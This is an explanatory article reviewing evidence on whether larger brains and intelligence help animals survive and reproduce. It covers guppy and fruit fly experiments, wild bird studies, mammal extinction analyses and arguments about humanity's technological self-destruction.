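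A better maze score matters to selection only if it affects survival or breeding. Kotrschal, Buechel and colleagues (2015), in *Brain size affects female but not male survival under predation threat*, built six artificial streams and put 800 guppies in each, with 200 males and 200 females from the large-brained lines and the same number from the small-brained lines. The fish lived without predators for six weeks. Only 57 of the 4,800 went missing, and brain size made no difference to which ones did. The researchers then added a pike cichlid, a natural predator of guppies, to each stream and counted the survivors every week for about three months.

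By the end, 50.2% of the large-brained females were alive, compared with 43.6% of the small-brained ones. Among males, 38.3% of the large-brained and 40.0% of the small-brained survived, a difference small enough to be chance. The researchers suspect that large-brained males lost any advantage because they are more colourful, which attracts females but also makes them easier for predators to see.

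The large-brained females' higher survival would roughly make up for their smaller broods. If the cichlids went on killing at the same rate, these females would live about 1.2 times as long on average. With 19% fewer young per brood, they would leave 1.2 × 0.81, or about 0.97 times as many young over their lives. This estimate is rough because it assumes that every brood is smaller by as much as the first, and it leaves out slower growth and the possibility that colourful sons attract more mates. The balance depends heavily on the number of predators, as it did for the imaginary animal in the worked example. With no predators in the stream, a larger brain didn't help the females survive, and they would still have had smaller broods.

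The large-brained females may have survived better because they took fewer risks. Guppies often swim up to a predator to inspect it, which is dangerous. In *Brain size affects the behavioural response to predators in female guppies*, van der Bijl, Thyselius and colleagues (2015) found that large-brained females spent less time inspecting a model predator. In a later experiment, reported in *Predation impacts brain allometry in female guppies*, the large females that survived predation had relatively larger brains than females kept without predators, but the small survivors had relatively smaller ones. Perhaps the benefits of a bigger brain outweigh its disadvantages only in large females.

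### Fruit flies bred to learn

Breeding for brain size tests intelligence only indirectly. In *Experimental evolution of learning ability in fruit flies*, Mery and Kawecki (2002) bred flies for learning itself over 51 generations. They offered the flies two places to lay eggs, one flavoured with orange and one with pineapple, and made one bitter with quinine, which flies can taste but not smell. Three hours later they offered both flavours again without the quinine. Flies that remembered the bitter taste kept avoiding that flavour. The researchers bred the next generation only from eggs laid on the flavour that had not been bitter. They switched the bitter flavour between generations so that an inborn preference for orange or pineapple would not be enough for a line of flies to keep being selected.

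The original flies showed no detectable learning in this test, but within about two dozen generations their descendants learned well. The descendants also got better at avoiding a smell that the researchers had paired with violent shaking, so their improvement was not limited to learning about fruit juice. The genes for better learning were already in the population, and a year or two of selection was enough to bring them together. This very modest improvement was clearly not hard to evolve, although Mayr thought difficulty might explain why high intelligence is rare. The question is why natural selection had not already produced it.

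One drawback of breeding fruit flies for learning seems to be that their larvae compete poorly for food. In *A fitness cost of learning ability in Drosophila melanogaster*, Mery and Kawecki (2003) put eggs from flies bred for learning, or from unselected flies, into vials with eggs from a white-eyed strain. They supplied so little food that fewer than half of the larvae could survive. The unselected flies made up about 80% of the survivors in their vials, but the flies bred for learning made up only about 55% in theirs. Crosses between separately selected populations ruled out inbreeding as the cause. When food was plentiful, the flies bred for learning were as likely to reach adulthood as the others.

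Burger, Kolss and colleagues (2008), in *Learning ability and longevity*, found that flies bred for learning also had lives 15% shorter on average than unselected flies. The researchers then tested flies that another experiment had bred for long life, and these were almost 40% worse at learning when young. The shorter lifespan may hardly matter outside the laboratory because, as Kawecki notes, wild flies seldom live long enough to grow old. Losing a contest for food as a larva is a much bigger handicap, since a fly that dies then leaves no young.

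This trade-off works in the other direction too. In *Reduced learning ability as a consequence of evolutionary adaptation to nutritional stress* (2008), Kolss and Kawecki reported that flies they bred on very poor food became better at surviving on it and worse at learning. Finding the same link from both directions makes the cost less likely to be an accident of one experiment.

Better learning may harm other insects much less. *What are the costs of learning?* describes parasitic wasps bred for fast learning that had no measurable loss in lifespan, fat reserves or number of eggs. But their learning declined again once the selection stopped, which suggests a small disadvantage that the researchers did not detect.

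### Testing wild birds and waiting

Laboratory animals live in artificial conditions, so the experiments cannot show whether the benefits of intelligence outweigh its drawbacks in the wild. The clearest evidence that they can comes from mountain chickadees, small North American birds that hide food and live on it through the winter. In *Spatial cognitive ability is associated with longevity in food-caching chickadees*, Welklin, Sonnenberg and colleagues tested the spatial memory of 227 wild birds, tracked how long they lived, and found that those with better memories tended to live longer. Chickadees breed once a year and lay about seven eggs, so even one extra year can add considerably to the number of offspring a bird produces.

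This kind of memory is also heritable, as Sol, Bateman-Neubert and colleagues (2025) explain in *The evolutionary puzzle of cognition*, a review of research on individual animals. Chickadees from places with harsher winters have better spatial memories, and experiments in which researchers raised nestlings from different places under the same conditions suggest that the difference is genetic. This makes the case for natural selection nearly complete. But a bird could be very good at remembering where seeds are without being good at solving new problems.

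Researchers gave wild Australian magpies four different tests, and birds with better overall scores had more breeding success. These scores are closer to what most people mean by intelligence than the chickadees' memory is. But learning in magpies does not appear to be significantly heritable, and selection can act only on heritable differences. For individuals, the chickadee evidence comes close to refuting Clarke's aphorism that intelligence has not been shown to have "any" survival value, but only as far as memory is concerned. The evidence for intelligence in the broader sense is suggestive but incomplete.

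In other studies, the benefits tend to disappear once researchers measure more of the animal's life. Female great tits that solved a problem laid more eggs than those that failed, but they were more likely to abandon their nests, so they gained little or nothing overall. Male New Zealand robins with better spatial memories raised more young per nesting attempt, but not over the whole season.

In a well-known study, *The quick are the dead*, Madden, Langley and colleagues (2018) found that pheasants that were slower to reverse a learned rule were more likely to survive after release. They reared chicks in captivity and taught them to find a mealworm by the position of the food wells in one year and by the colour of the wells in the next. The researchers then reversed the rule, so that the previously empty wells held the worms, and measured how much each chick improved. At ten weeks old the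 birds went into an unroofed pen in the countryside, which they were free to leave. Of the 154 birds in the analysis, 76 were alive 60 days later, and these had been about 30% slower than the rest to reverse what they had learned.

Birds that learned the first rule quickly were more likely to survive if they were heavy, but less likely if they were light. The result for reversal is less solid than the paper's title suggests, because it was statistically significant only in the first of the two years when the researchers analysed them separately.

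If the effect is real, the feeders may explain it. The researchers had set out 36 of them around the farm, in addition to the food in the pen. A bird that found a good feeder and kept using it would eat well, get to know the nearby hiding places and meet fewer foxes. A flexible bird might go looking for something better that it didn't need. The evidence for this is patchy. Fast reversers had been more exploratory as chicks, but exploratory chicks were not more likely to die. Sol and colleagues suggest instead that the slow reversers had initially formed stronger associations, which were harder to undo. That would make them the better learners, but there is little support for this in the pheasant data, because chicks that learned the first rule quickly were, if anything, slightly quicker to reverse it.

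### What the field studies add up to

Madden, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *How does cognition determine an individual’s fitness?*, reviewed 45 studies of 26 species. Between them the studies reported 211 relationships between a cognitive test and some measure of survival or breeding:

| Result | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No significant relationship | 149 | 71% |
| Better performers did better | 48 | 23% |
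| Better performers did worse | 14 | 7% |

The researchers had planned a meta-analysis, which would have combined the sizes of the effects, but they decided that the data were not good enough and counted results instead. If cognition had no effect, about 11 of the 211 results would still be significant by chance at the usual 5% threshold, half of them in each direction. The 48 positive results are far more than the five or so expected by chance. But studies that find something are easier to publish, none of these studies had registered its plans in advance, and larger samples were less likely to show a significant relationship. These three facts suggest that the literature exaggerates the benefits.

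Brains may still be useful even when a study finds no relationship. Perhaps every bird in the population is already clever enough for the problems it meets, so small differences have no effect. The studies Sol and colleagues discuss also typically lasted only two or three years. If intelligence saves lives mainly in the one terrible winter in twenty, most of these studies would have missed the benefit.

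The review also found that a significant link was much more likely for survival (about 43%) than for breeding (about 9%), after allowing for other differences between the studies. Most measures of breeding covered a single season, which is a poor guide to a long-lived animal's lifetime total, so the link with breeding may be stronger than these figures suggest. Even so, *Demonstrating the reproductive consequences of cognition* (2025) concludes that after more than a decade of such field tests there is still no compelling evidence that better performers have more young.

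### Human survival and human fertility

In humans, too, the evidence that more intelligent individuals live longer is much stronger than the evidence that they have more children. In 1947 nearly every 11-year-old at school in Scotland took the same intelligence test. *Childhood intelligence in relation to major causes of death* (Catherine Calvin and colleagues, 2017) linked the scores of about 65,000 of these children to death records up to 2015. A childhood score 15 points higher was associated with a death rate about 25% lower from coronary heart disease and 28% lower from respiratory disease.

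*Honeybee Associative Learning Performance and Metabolic Stress Resilience Are Positively Associated*, a paper on bees that begins with the human evidence, says that childhood intelligence scores can predict mortality about as strongly as smoking does. The link largely remains after researchers allow for birth weight and the parents' social position.

It is less clear whether intelligence itself keeps these people alive. Higher scorers may get safer jobs or look after their health better, in which case intelligence does help. But some people may have bodies that work well in general, which would give them both a good brain and a long life. Similarly, Khan, Lkhagva and colleagues (2025) report in *Genetic association of intelligence with longevity in Drosophila melanogaster* that a more stable genome contributed to both better learning and longer life in their flies. Burger and colleagues,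 however, had found that flies gained one at the expense of the other.

Even if intelligence prolongs human life, most of the extra years come too late to affect fitness much. Someone who avoids a heart attack at 70 has usually finished having children. Grandparents can help their grandchildren survive, so the later years may add to fitness, but probably much less than another child would.

The evidence on how many children people have points the other way. Augustine Kong and colleagues (2017), in *Selection against variants in the genome associated with educational attainment*, studied 129,808 Icelanders born between 1910 and 1990. They gave each person a score based on many genetic variants, each linked to slightly more or less schooling. People with higher scores tended to have fewer children and to have them later, and the average score fell by about 0.01 standard deviations per decade.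 At that rate, a fall of one standard deviation would take about a thousand years.

The Icelandic study examined genetic variants linked to schooling, not intelligence itself, and those variants might work through patience, ambition or health as well as through the ability to learn. Twentieth-century Iceland was also very different from the world in which large human brains evolved. Nearly all Icelandic children born late in that century survived to adulthood and contraception was available, so family size depended largely on when people started having children and how many they wanted. In a band of hunter-gatherers where many children died, a parent who was better at finding food might have raised more children. Still, the two human studies show that a trait can be associated with a longer life without being associated with more descendants, and natural selection depends on the number of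 descendants.

### When intelligence pays

According to *Nematode mind* (2025), selection favours learning when conditions vary within an animal's lifetime but remain fairly predictable. An inborn response works when nothing changes, and avoids the mistakes that come with learning, while random change makes what an animal learned yesterday useless today. A chickadee hides food in different places each year, but the places stay the same all winter, so remembering them is very useful. The pheasants' feeders stayed full, so the birds had little to gain from looking elsewhere.

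Calvin uses chimpanzees in Uganda to illustrate how long an animal may have to wait to benefit from its versatility. When the chimpanzees reach a grove of fruit trees, they often find monkeys with brains half the size already stripping it. They can turn to termites, or sometimes eat a monkey, but the competition severely limits their numbers. If a sudden drought killed the fruit trees, many of the monkeys would starve while the chimpanzees got by on other food. A biologist who watched for three ordinary years would see the chimpanzees lose fruit to the monkeys, but would miss this advantage.

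The harm a mistake does also matters. A chickadee that looks in the wrong crevice loses a few seconds and can try another. A young animal that has to learn about snakes by being bitten may die from the first bite, so an inborn fear of snakes is safer. Intelligence can still help with deadly dangers if an animal can learn about them from a distance or by watching others.

A shortage of food makes intelligence a disadvantage mainly when being clever doesn't help an animal find more. A brain that uses a lot of energy should be harder to sustain when food is short, and the fly larvae that were good learners did fall behind then. Nothing they learned could increase the food in their vial. The chickadees that rely most on memory, however, live where winters are harshest, and remembering where they hid their seeds lets them eat. The guppies in the streams had almost as much food as they could eat,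 so that experiment may have understated the disadvantage of a large brain in the wild.

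## Whether larger-brained species are less likely to die out

A good memory may help a chickadee outlive its neighbours without making chickadees as a species less likely to die out. To learn whether intelligence protects species, biologists have compared hundreds of them at a time. They nearly always use brain size in place of intelligence, because nobody can give so many species the same test. Their results conflict. Among ancient mammals, larger-brained species were less likely to die out, but among mammals alive today, larger-brained species are more likely to be endangered.

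### The cognitive buffer and slow breeding

The main reason to expect large-brained species to last is the cognitive buffer hypothesis, the idea that a large brain lets an animal change its behaviour when conditions change, and so survive problems that would kill a less adaptable one. In Stanford University's *Brain size might put mammals at extinction risk, Stanford research shows*, the biologist Eric Abelson gives the example of an animal in a cooling climate, which may be unable to grow thicker fur but could build a warmer nest or spend more time in the sun.

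The hypothesis began as an explanation of how individuals make up for the disadvantages of a large brain. Large-brained animals start breeding late, but if they also die less often, they have more years in which to breed. González-Lagos, Sol and Reader, in *Large-brained mammals live longer*, tested this on 493 species and found that mammals with larger brains for their body size live longer and have longer reproductive lives. Scientific American's *Being Bird-Brained Is Not So Bad* reports that in roughly 220 bird species, adults were less likely to die if their brains were relatively large. Large-brained birds and mammals are also more likely to establish themselves when people release them somewhere new, which is a more direct test of coping with change.

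However, large brains also slow reproduction, and a species that breeds slowly takes a long time to recover from a disaster. *Slowly but Surely* (Song and van Schaik, 2025) cites comparisons across primates in which species with relative brain size one standard deviation larger tend to start breeding 0.6 standard deviations later and have 0.5 standard deviations fewer births a year, while their maximum lifespan is only 0.2 standard deviations longer. Even with no deaths, populations of the largest-brained primates could grow only very slowly.

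Suppose one population can grow by 20% a year and another by 2%, and a drought kills half of each. The first recovers in about four years and the second in 35. If hunters then start killing an extra 5% of each population every year, the first still grows, but the second shrinks by about 3% a year and halves in 22 years. Intelligence could save the second population only if it prevented about three fifths of the deaths from hunting.

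Song and van Schaik wondered how such large brains could have evolved, and suspected that earlier research had overlooked the young. In a study of 18 species of wild primates, they found that young females were more likely to reach breeding age in species with larger brains relative to body size. The difference was already visible in the first year of life. Perhaps large-brained parents are better at feeding and protecting their young. But Song and van Schaik acknowledge that the young may instead survive better because mothers in slow-breeding species take fewer risks. They also chose populations that nobody hunted and that lived in largely undisturbed habitats, so their results cannot show that large brains protect primates from people.

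### Mammals that have already died out

*A Big Brain Was a Good Thing for Ancient Carnivores*, from the University of Texas at Austin, describes Abelson's use of fossils to study actual extinctions among 224 species of carnivores that lived between 40 million and 12,000 years ago. Species with larger brains for their body size were much less likely to die out in any given period. Doubling the size of the brain went with considerably lower odds of extinction for an animal the size of a weasel, but made little difference for the heaviest tenth of the species.

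*Small brains predisposed Late Quaternary mammals to extinction* (Dembitzer, Castiglione and colleagues, 2022) examines a more recent wave of extinctions, in which many of the world's largest land mammals died out between about 115,000 and 500 years ago. Researchers usually blame climate change, human hunters or both. The team compared 50 extinct species with 291 living ones. Brains do not fossilize, so the team used the volume of the space inside the skull as a measure of brain size.

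In a simple comparison, the living species had brains 83% larger than those of extinct species of the same weight. The difference fell to 53% when the researchers allowed for differences between the main groups of mammals, and to 14% when they allowed for the whole family tree. It fell so far because related species tend to have similar brains and often share the same fate. Sloths and their relatives, for example, had small brains, and all their giant species died out. In the data, the heaviest extinct member of this group weighed about 4.6 tonnes, and the heaviest living one, the giant anteater, weighs 24 kilograms. Counting each extinct sloth species as separate evidence against small brains would repeat Mayr's mistake with the beetles, so 14% is the fairest of the three figures.

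A 14% difference in brain size may still have mattered. The team's main model of extinction implies that a species with a brain 14% larger than another of the same weight had a little over half the other's odds of dying out, although the estimate is imprecise. Body size mattered more. Body size and ancestry together explained 81% of the variation in which species died out, by the researchers' measure of fit, and adding brain size raised this to 84%.

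Geography may account for some of the apparent benefit of larger brains. The groups with the smallest brains lived mainly in South America and Australia, where extinctions were most severe, perhaps because the animals there had never met humans. The models allowed for ancestry but not for continent. Dembitzer and colleagues contrast living elephants with their extinct relative the American mastodon, which had a comparatively small brain. But elephants live in Africa and Asia, where animals had much longer to get used to people.

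Schowanek, Sheil and colleagues (2026) did allow for geography in *Predictors of extinction risk in large tropical forest mammals*. Their model included whether each species lived in the American, African or Asian tropics. Across 210 species over the last 130,000 years, small brains were still associated with a higher risk of extinction, which makes geography less convincing as a full explanation. But only 11 of those species have died out worldwide, and some of the brain measurements came from Dembitzer and colleagues, so the two studies are not fully independent.

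### Living mammals and path analysis

Researchers assess the extinction risk of living species using the Red List of the International Union for Conservation of Nature, which grades species from "least concern" to "critically endangered". *Brain size is correlated with endangerment status in mammals* (Abelson, 2016) compared these grades with brain size relative to body size. According to Inquirer's *Big-brained mammals more likely to go extinct*, the study used more than 1,650 specimens from 160 species in the Americas and a second set of over 600 species from around the world. Mammals with larger brains for their body size were more likely to be endangered, especially if their bodies were small.

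This was the opposite of what Abelson had found in the fossils and of his preliminary result for small living mammals, which Scientific American's *Mostly the Big-Brained Survive* had reported. That analysis covered 147 North American species, so the answer may depend heavily on which species a researcher includes. A correlation between brain size and endangerment also can't show whether large brains are harmful themselves or merely occur in species that are vulnerable for another reason.

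Gonzalez-Voyer, González-Suárez and colleagues (2016), in *Larger brain size indirectly increases vulnerability to extinction in mammals*, tried to separate these possibilities using path analysis. In this method, researchers draw a diagram with arrows showing which traits might affect which others. For example, one arrow might run from brain size to late weaning, and another from late weaning to extinction risk. A third might run directly from brain size to extinction risk, to represent any other effects of a large brain, such as helping the animal find new food.

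An indirect effect is the product of the effects at each step. Suppose one extra unit of brain size delays weaning by 0.5 units, and each unit of delay adds 0.4 units of extinction risk. The indirect effect is then 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.2 units of extra risk. If a larger brain also directly lowers risk by 0.3 units, the total effect is a reduction of 0.1 units. A simple correlation would show only this total and hide the risk added by later weaning.

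Researchers can also test each diagram against data. If a diagram has no direct arrow from brain size to risk, brain size should not help predict risk among species that have the same values for the traits in between. If it does, the diagram is wrong. Gonzalez-Voyer and colleagues tested 36 diagrams on 474 species, about a tenth of living mammal species, and allowed for shared ancestry. The data ruled out every diagram in which only body size, or only brain size, directly affected the pace of reproduction and population density. The 12 that passed included effects of both.

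The best diagram linked larger brains to longer pregnancies, later weaning and smaller litters, and linked the first two to a higher risk of extinction. It had no direct arrow between brain size and extinction risk. The researchers concluded that the disadvantages of a large brain now outweigh its benefits for many mammals.

The researchers' evidence for the disadvantages of large brains is better than their evidence that the benefits are small. In a follow-up analysis, they estimated the direct effect of brain size on risk as 0.41, with a 95% credible interval from −1.07 to 2.11. Negative values mean lower risk, so the data are compatible with a useful direct benefit, a direct harm or no direct effect. Path analysis also depends on researchers correctly specifying which variables affect which. They assumed that large brains slow reproduction, partly because earlier work suggested it. If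 slow reproduction instead makes it easier for large brains to evolve, large-brained species would still be vulnerable, but not because of their brains.

Among the 94 primate species in the data, larger brains were linked to higher extinction risk both directly and indirectly, whereas in carnivores and even-toed hoofed mammals the link was only indirect. The study doesn't explain the direct link. Asanbe (2026), in *Assessing patterns of extinction risk amongst mammal species in Nigeria*, notes that hunters and wildlife traders often target large-brained species, which might be part of the reason.

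Asanbe's analysis of 314 species found that brain mass was the most consistent predictor of being threatened, whether by farming, construction, hunting or climate change. However, the analysis used the brain's absolute weight, and Nigerian mammals range in size from bats to elephants. Asanbe also excluded combinations of traits that were too closely correlated, as brain and body weight usually are, so the result may partly reflect body size.

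Large brains may also make mammals vulnerable by making them scarce. The University of Reading's *Survival of the thickest* describes a study of hundreds of land mammals in which larger-brained species tended to live at lower densities. When fewer animals live in a forest, a disease or a few hunters can more easily kill them all.

### Birds that try new things

Large brains do not seem to endanger birds in the same way. Gonzalez-Voyer and colleagues suggest that this is because many bird mothers have help raising their chicks, so a larger brain need not mean fewer young.

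Researchers also have a better measure than brain size for birds, because birdwatchers like to report unusual behaviour. Ducatez, Sol and colleagues (2020), in *Behavioural plasticity is associated with reduced extinction risk in birds*, searched 204 ornithology journals for reports of birds eating new foods or finding food in new ways. They found more than 3,800 cases, including cormorants in New Zealand that timed their fishing to the ferries, whose propellers confused the fish.

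Across 8,641 bird species, those that observers had seen doing something new were at lower risk of extinction and more likely to have stable or growing populations. Among the 1,248 species with at least one such report, those with more reports were at lower risk.

Common birds are easier to watch, so they might seem more inventive than they are. The team allowed for this by counting the scientific papers about each species and noting whether it lived in cities, and the result held. Some bias could remain, because people have few chances to see a rare bird do anything unusual, however many papers scientists write about it. This is still the best evidence that flexible behaviour protects species, because the team measured the behaviour itself.

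Other research on birds offers less support for the cognitive buffer hypothesis. Airhart (2025), in *Big Brains and Big Ranges Might Not Save Birds from Climate Change*, describes a study of the climates that birds live in. Labroots (2025) reports that it covered 1,471 species, and that those with larger brains for their body size seemed less able to adapt to other climates. This finding concerns future risk rather than recorded extinctions. *Alternative ecological strategies*, a study of where birds with different brain sizes live, found that large brains help resident birds cope with harsh winters. It also concluded that small brains can work equally well in birds that can endure food shortages or produce many young.

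### Why the studies disagree

Schowanek and colleagues think much of the conflict comes from leaving out extinct species. A study of living mammals includes elephants, which have large brains, breed slowly and are endangered, but not the extinct giant ground sloths. If small brains contributed to the sloths' extinction, such a study omits the strongest evidence for the benefit of a large brain.

The team could test this with the species in their own data. When they removed those that had already disappeared, small brains no longer predicted which of the rest would vanish from a region or a particular forest, but large brains did not become a disadvantage either. Leaving out species that have already disappeared can therefore explain why studies of living mammals find no benefit, but not why Abelson and Gonzalez-Voyer found a disadvantage. The comparison is imperfect because 56 of the 64 forest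 sites were at least partly inside protected areas, where vulnerable animals may be safer than usual.

Abelson's explanation is that humans have changed what kills species. Intelligence may help an animal survive a century of cold, but not the destruction of its forest. The evolutionary biologist Susanne Shultz made a similar point in Inside Science's *Big Brains Help Humans, May Spell Bad News For Other Mammals* (2016). Shultz said that small, hunted and scattered populations are so vulnerable that "no amount of clever thinking can help animals out of these extinction traps".

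The bird study supports only part of this. Inventive species coped better with habitat destruction, a threat that Abelson thought no animal could overcome through intelligence. Birds can fly to another wood and try the food there, so they may have options that most mammals lack. Inventiveness did not help against hunting or invasive species. In McGill University's *Innovative birds are less vulnerable to extinction*, Daniel Sol attributes the result for hunting to inventive species' long generations, which make their losses hard to replace.

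The mammal data fit Sol's explanation of hunting. Among 228 species that people hunt or otherwise exploit, Gonzalez-Voyer and colleagues found that long pregnancies and late weaning went with higher risk. They found no such pattern in 40 species that faced habitat loss without hunting, but only 11 of those were threatened, so they could easily have missed a real effect.

However, hunting alone cannot explain why the pattern reversed, because people probably also hunted many of the mammals that died out in the late Quaternary, when larger-brained species were more likely to survive. It is plausible that clever animals could learn to avoid people with spears but not guns and roads, though none of these studies tested this.

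Hunters' preference for large animals does not explain the modern disadvantage of larger-brained species either. The main studies control for body size, so larger-brained species should not appear more at risk just because they tend to be bigger and attract hunters. If hunting of large animals caused the disadvantage, the effect should also be greatest in large species, but Abelson found it was greatest in small ones.

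Brain size may be a poor measure of intelligence. *Brains, innovations, tools and cultural transmission* supports using relative brain size, because it reports that bird and primate species with larger brains for their body size use tools and invent new behaviour more often. But *Behavioral innovation promotes alien bird invasions* found practically no correlation between brain size and innovation in 144 species of birds that people had introduced to new places. *Problem-solving skills are predicted by technical innovations in the wild* describes tests of 203 birds from 15 species. The larger-brained species were better at getting food out of puzzles, but no better at learning associations, reversing them or controlling their impulses.

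A poor measure of intelligence usually makes real relationships look weaker, but would not by itself make a benefit look like a harm. However, brain size seems to be correlated much more reliably with slow reproduction than with intelligence. Studies that use brain size are therefore likely to detect the disadvantage of a large brain and miss some of the benefit. This may be why the bird study that counted new behaviour found a clear advantage, while studies of brain size in living mammals did not.

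The most likely explanation combines several of these. Large brains probably helped mammal species survive when they had time to recover from their losses. The same species are in more danger now that people kill slow-breeding animals faster than they can reproduce. The old benefit is hard to see in living mammals because the giant species are gone, and brain size makes it even harder to see.

### The claim that big-brained animals die out just as fast

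Alun Anderson, then editor-in-chief of the magazine New Scientist, took a more sceptical view in *Why are humans smarter than other animals?* (Anderson, 2001), written when the website Edge asked its contributors which questions had disappeared. He complained that biologists kept asking how humans got such big brains and never whether a big brain was useful. He wrote that across a wide range of organisms, those with bigger brains are generally no more successful and go extinct "just as fast" as the rest.

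Anderson cited no data for this claim, and the studies of extinction described above all came later. They do not support equal extinction rates in mammals. The fossil studies found that larger-brained species died out less often, while the studies of living species found that larger-brained ones are in greater danger. Anderson could still be right about organisms in general, because none of these studies compares mammals with insects or worms.

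Anderson's example was the cockroach, which is far more numerous than humans and has been around far longer. But there are thousands of cockroach species and only one human species. To compare extinction rates, Anderson would need to know how long a single cockroach species lasts, and the age of the whole group is weak evidence of that.

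## Whether technological intelligence endangers its own species

Humans may have built technology that could wipe out their own species, which no other animal has done. Other animals are therefore a poor guide to whether human intelligence will help the human species last. In his 1996 lecture *Life in the Universe*, the physicist Stephen Hawking said it was not clear that intelligence has any "long-term survival value", since bacteria would live on even if humans wiped out all other life on Earth.

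Hawking was worried because human knowledge grows much faster than human nature changes. He estimated that the useful information in human DNA has changed by about one bit a year since our ancestors were apes. New books in English add about a hundred billion bits a year, though he thought most of this information was garbage. People therefore have modern weapons but the aggressive impulses of cave dwellers. Killing rivals and taking their food used to help the killers survive, but the same impulses could now start a nuclear war that destroys everyone.

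The comparison with bacteria adds little to this. Bacteria would also outlast mice and oak trees, which are not in danger from their own intelligence. It would be fairer to compare humans with similar animals with much simpler technology, such as *Homo erectus*. The point about instincts is more serious, but it concerns aggression as much as intelligence. Hawking expected people to learn to alter both aggression and intelligence by genetic engineering, and he thought that a species that made itself less self-destructive would probably spread to other stars.

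### The "lethal mutation"

The linguist and political writer Noam Chomsky attributed a stronger claim to Ernst Mayr. In his 2010 talk *Human intelligence and the environment*, he said Mayr had basically argued in his debate with Sagan that intelligence is "a kind of lethal mutation". The phrase does not appear in that 1995 debate. In a later essay, *Prospects for Survival*, Chomsky introduces it with "In other words", which suggests the paraphrase is his own. Other writers now treat the phrase as Mayr's. In *Are We Too Smart for Our Own Good?*, Heinberg (2025) writes that Mayr reached this conclusion late in life, but quotes only the debate with Sagan.

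Mayr argued that high intelligence rarely evolves, not that it kills the species that has it. He came closest to that second claim when he said that civilizations are inevitably short-lived, counting at least 20 in the last 10,000 years. But a people usually survives the end of its civilization. The Maya abandoned many of their great cities over a thousand years ago, and millions of people still speak Mayan languages.

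"Lethal mutation" is also a misleading term for human intelligence. In genetics, a lethal mutation kills its carriers, usually before they can breed, so it cannot spread through a population as the genes behind human intelligence did.

Chomsky explains the danger in terms of what economists call externalities, the effects of a deal on other people. When two people agree on the sale of a car, each tries to get a good deal and ignores the pollution and traffic jams the car will add to. A chief executive who took externalities into account would soon lose business to a competitor who didn't, or be replaced. Everyone can therefore act sensibly within the rules of a market and still produce a disaster. Chomsky pointed out that nobody can rescue the species after an environmental crisis the way governments can rescue banks after a financial one.

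### Evolutionary suicide

Natural selection can produce disasters of the same kind. The review *Evolutionary suicide* (2005) uses the term for cases where a healthy population evolves until it can no longer sustain itself. In *Self-extinction through optimizing selection* (2013), Parvinen and Dieckmann compare this to the tragedy of the commons, in which each herder sharing a pasture gains by adding another animal, and the herders keep adding animals until no grass is left.

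A model of soil microbes shows how this can happen. The microbes in *A multi-scale eco-evolutionary model of cooperation* release enzymes that break down dead matter into food, which their neighbours can absorb as easily as they can. In simplified form, a microbe that spends a share *s* of its resources on enzymes has a growth rate of

(1 − *s*) × *G* − *m*

where *m* is the death rate and *G* is the rate at which a microbe that made no enzymes could multiply on the food now available. Suppose that every microbe spends 20%, *G* is 0.5 a day and *m* is 0.4 a day. Growth is then 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.4, or zero, so the population is steady. A mutant that spends only 10% grows at 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.4, or 0.05 a day, and spreads.

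One mutant among millions hardly affects the food supply. But when its descendants have replaced all the others, the population makes less enzyme and everyone has less food. A mutant that devotes 5% to enzymes can then take over in the same way. However scarce food becomes, a microbe that devotes less to enzymes grows faster than its neighbours. Selection therefore keeps reducing enzyme production until the population can no longer feed itself and dies out. This result holds for a single large, isolated population. In a small one, microbes that cooperate may survive by chance.

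Evolutionary suicide is common in models, and according to Ferriere and Legendre a single change in a trait can cause it. *Cannibalism prevents evolutionary suicide*, a paper on predators that change their diet as they grow, acknowledges that evidence from real populations is much scarcer. Some comes from an experiment by Fiegna and Velicer (2003), described in *Competitive fates of bacterial social parasites*, on bacteria that gather when starving and cooperate to form hardy spores. They mixed normal bacteria with "cheaters", which benefit from this cooperation without doing their share, and put the mixtures through several rounds of starvation and regrowth. Some cheaters persisted, but others became so common that the population died out.

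Models can also be wrong about how animals behave. One predicted that genetically modified fish could destroy a wild population, because the modified males would be large and win most matings but father weaker young. *Transgenic Common Carp Do Not Have the Ability to Expand Populations* reports paternity tests on 1,138 young carp. Small males had also bred successfully, so the modified gene did not have the mating advantage the model required.

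Fossils suggest that competition among males may endanger a whole species. Ostracods are tiny crustaceans with hinged shells, and in many species the males have longer shells that hold a large sperm pump. Martins, Puckett and colleagues (2018), in *High male sexual investment as a driver of extinction in fossil ostracods*, traced 93 species through rocks in Mississippi that are between 84 and 66 million years old. The species whose males invested most in reproduction had an estimated extinction rate of 0.64 per million years, compared with 0.06 for those whose males invested least. These rates imply average species lifespans of 1.6 million and 15.5 million years. Rocks in Alabama gave similar results. The study cannot prove that the males' large organs caused the extinctions, but the results are what we would expect if males competed by using resources that the species needed to survive.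 *Approaches to Macroevolution* mentions other possible conflicts of this kind, including selection for large bodies in mammals and for self-fertilization in plants.

### Where the comparison with technology fails

Technology creates a problem that resembles the microbes' in some ways. A person who burns coal gets all the heat but suffers only a tiny part of the damage, and would make almost no difference to the climate by stopping alone. Humans also live on a single planet, so no other population could replace them if they died out.

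A closer parallel to pollution involves no evolution. *Modifying and reacting to the environmental pH can drive bacterial interactions* describes *Pseudomonas veronii*, a bacterium that grows best in relatively acidic surroundings but makes them less acidic as it grows. In the laboratory, this change could kill the whole population. When the researchers added more buffer, a chemical that slows changes in acidity, the population survived.

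However, evolutionary suicide works by changing which genes are common, whereas dangerous technologies such as nuclear weapons spread without genetic change. People can therefore give up a technology much faster than a species can lose a trait.

Unlike microbes, people can also foresee danger and agree on rules. Chomsky himself credits bank regulation after the crash of the 1920s with preventing financial crises for decades, until governments dismantled it. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025) reports that the number of nuclear warheads has fallen from a peak of over 70,000 in the 1980s to about 12,500, but that countries have since let important arms treaties lapse. Agreements can fail, but no comparable result shows that human extinction is inevitable, as the microbes' extinction was in the model.

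### How long species last

Chomsky also cites Mayr's estimate that a species lasts 100,000 years on average, and suggests that humans may have "outlived our allotted time". The oldest fossils usually assigned to *Homo sapiens*, from Morocco, are about 315,000 years old, so humans have already lasted about three times as long as Mayr's average.

But Mayr also wrote that widespread, populous species can last for millions of years, and humans are both. Other estimates are also much longer than 100,000 years. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) cites fossil studies that put the extinction rate of mammals at 0.4 to 1.8 per million years for each species. At these rates, a species lasts about 560,000 to 2.5 million years on average. The typical species of hominin, the group that includes humans and their extinct relatives, lasted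 about 620,000 years, or 970,000 after a correction for gaps in the fossil record. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years, and humans have so far neither survived unusually long nor died out unusually early.

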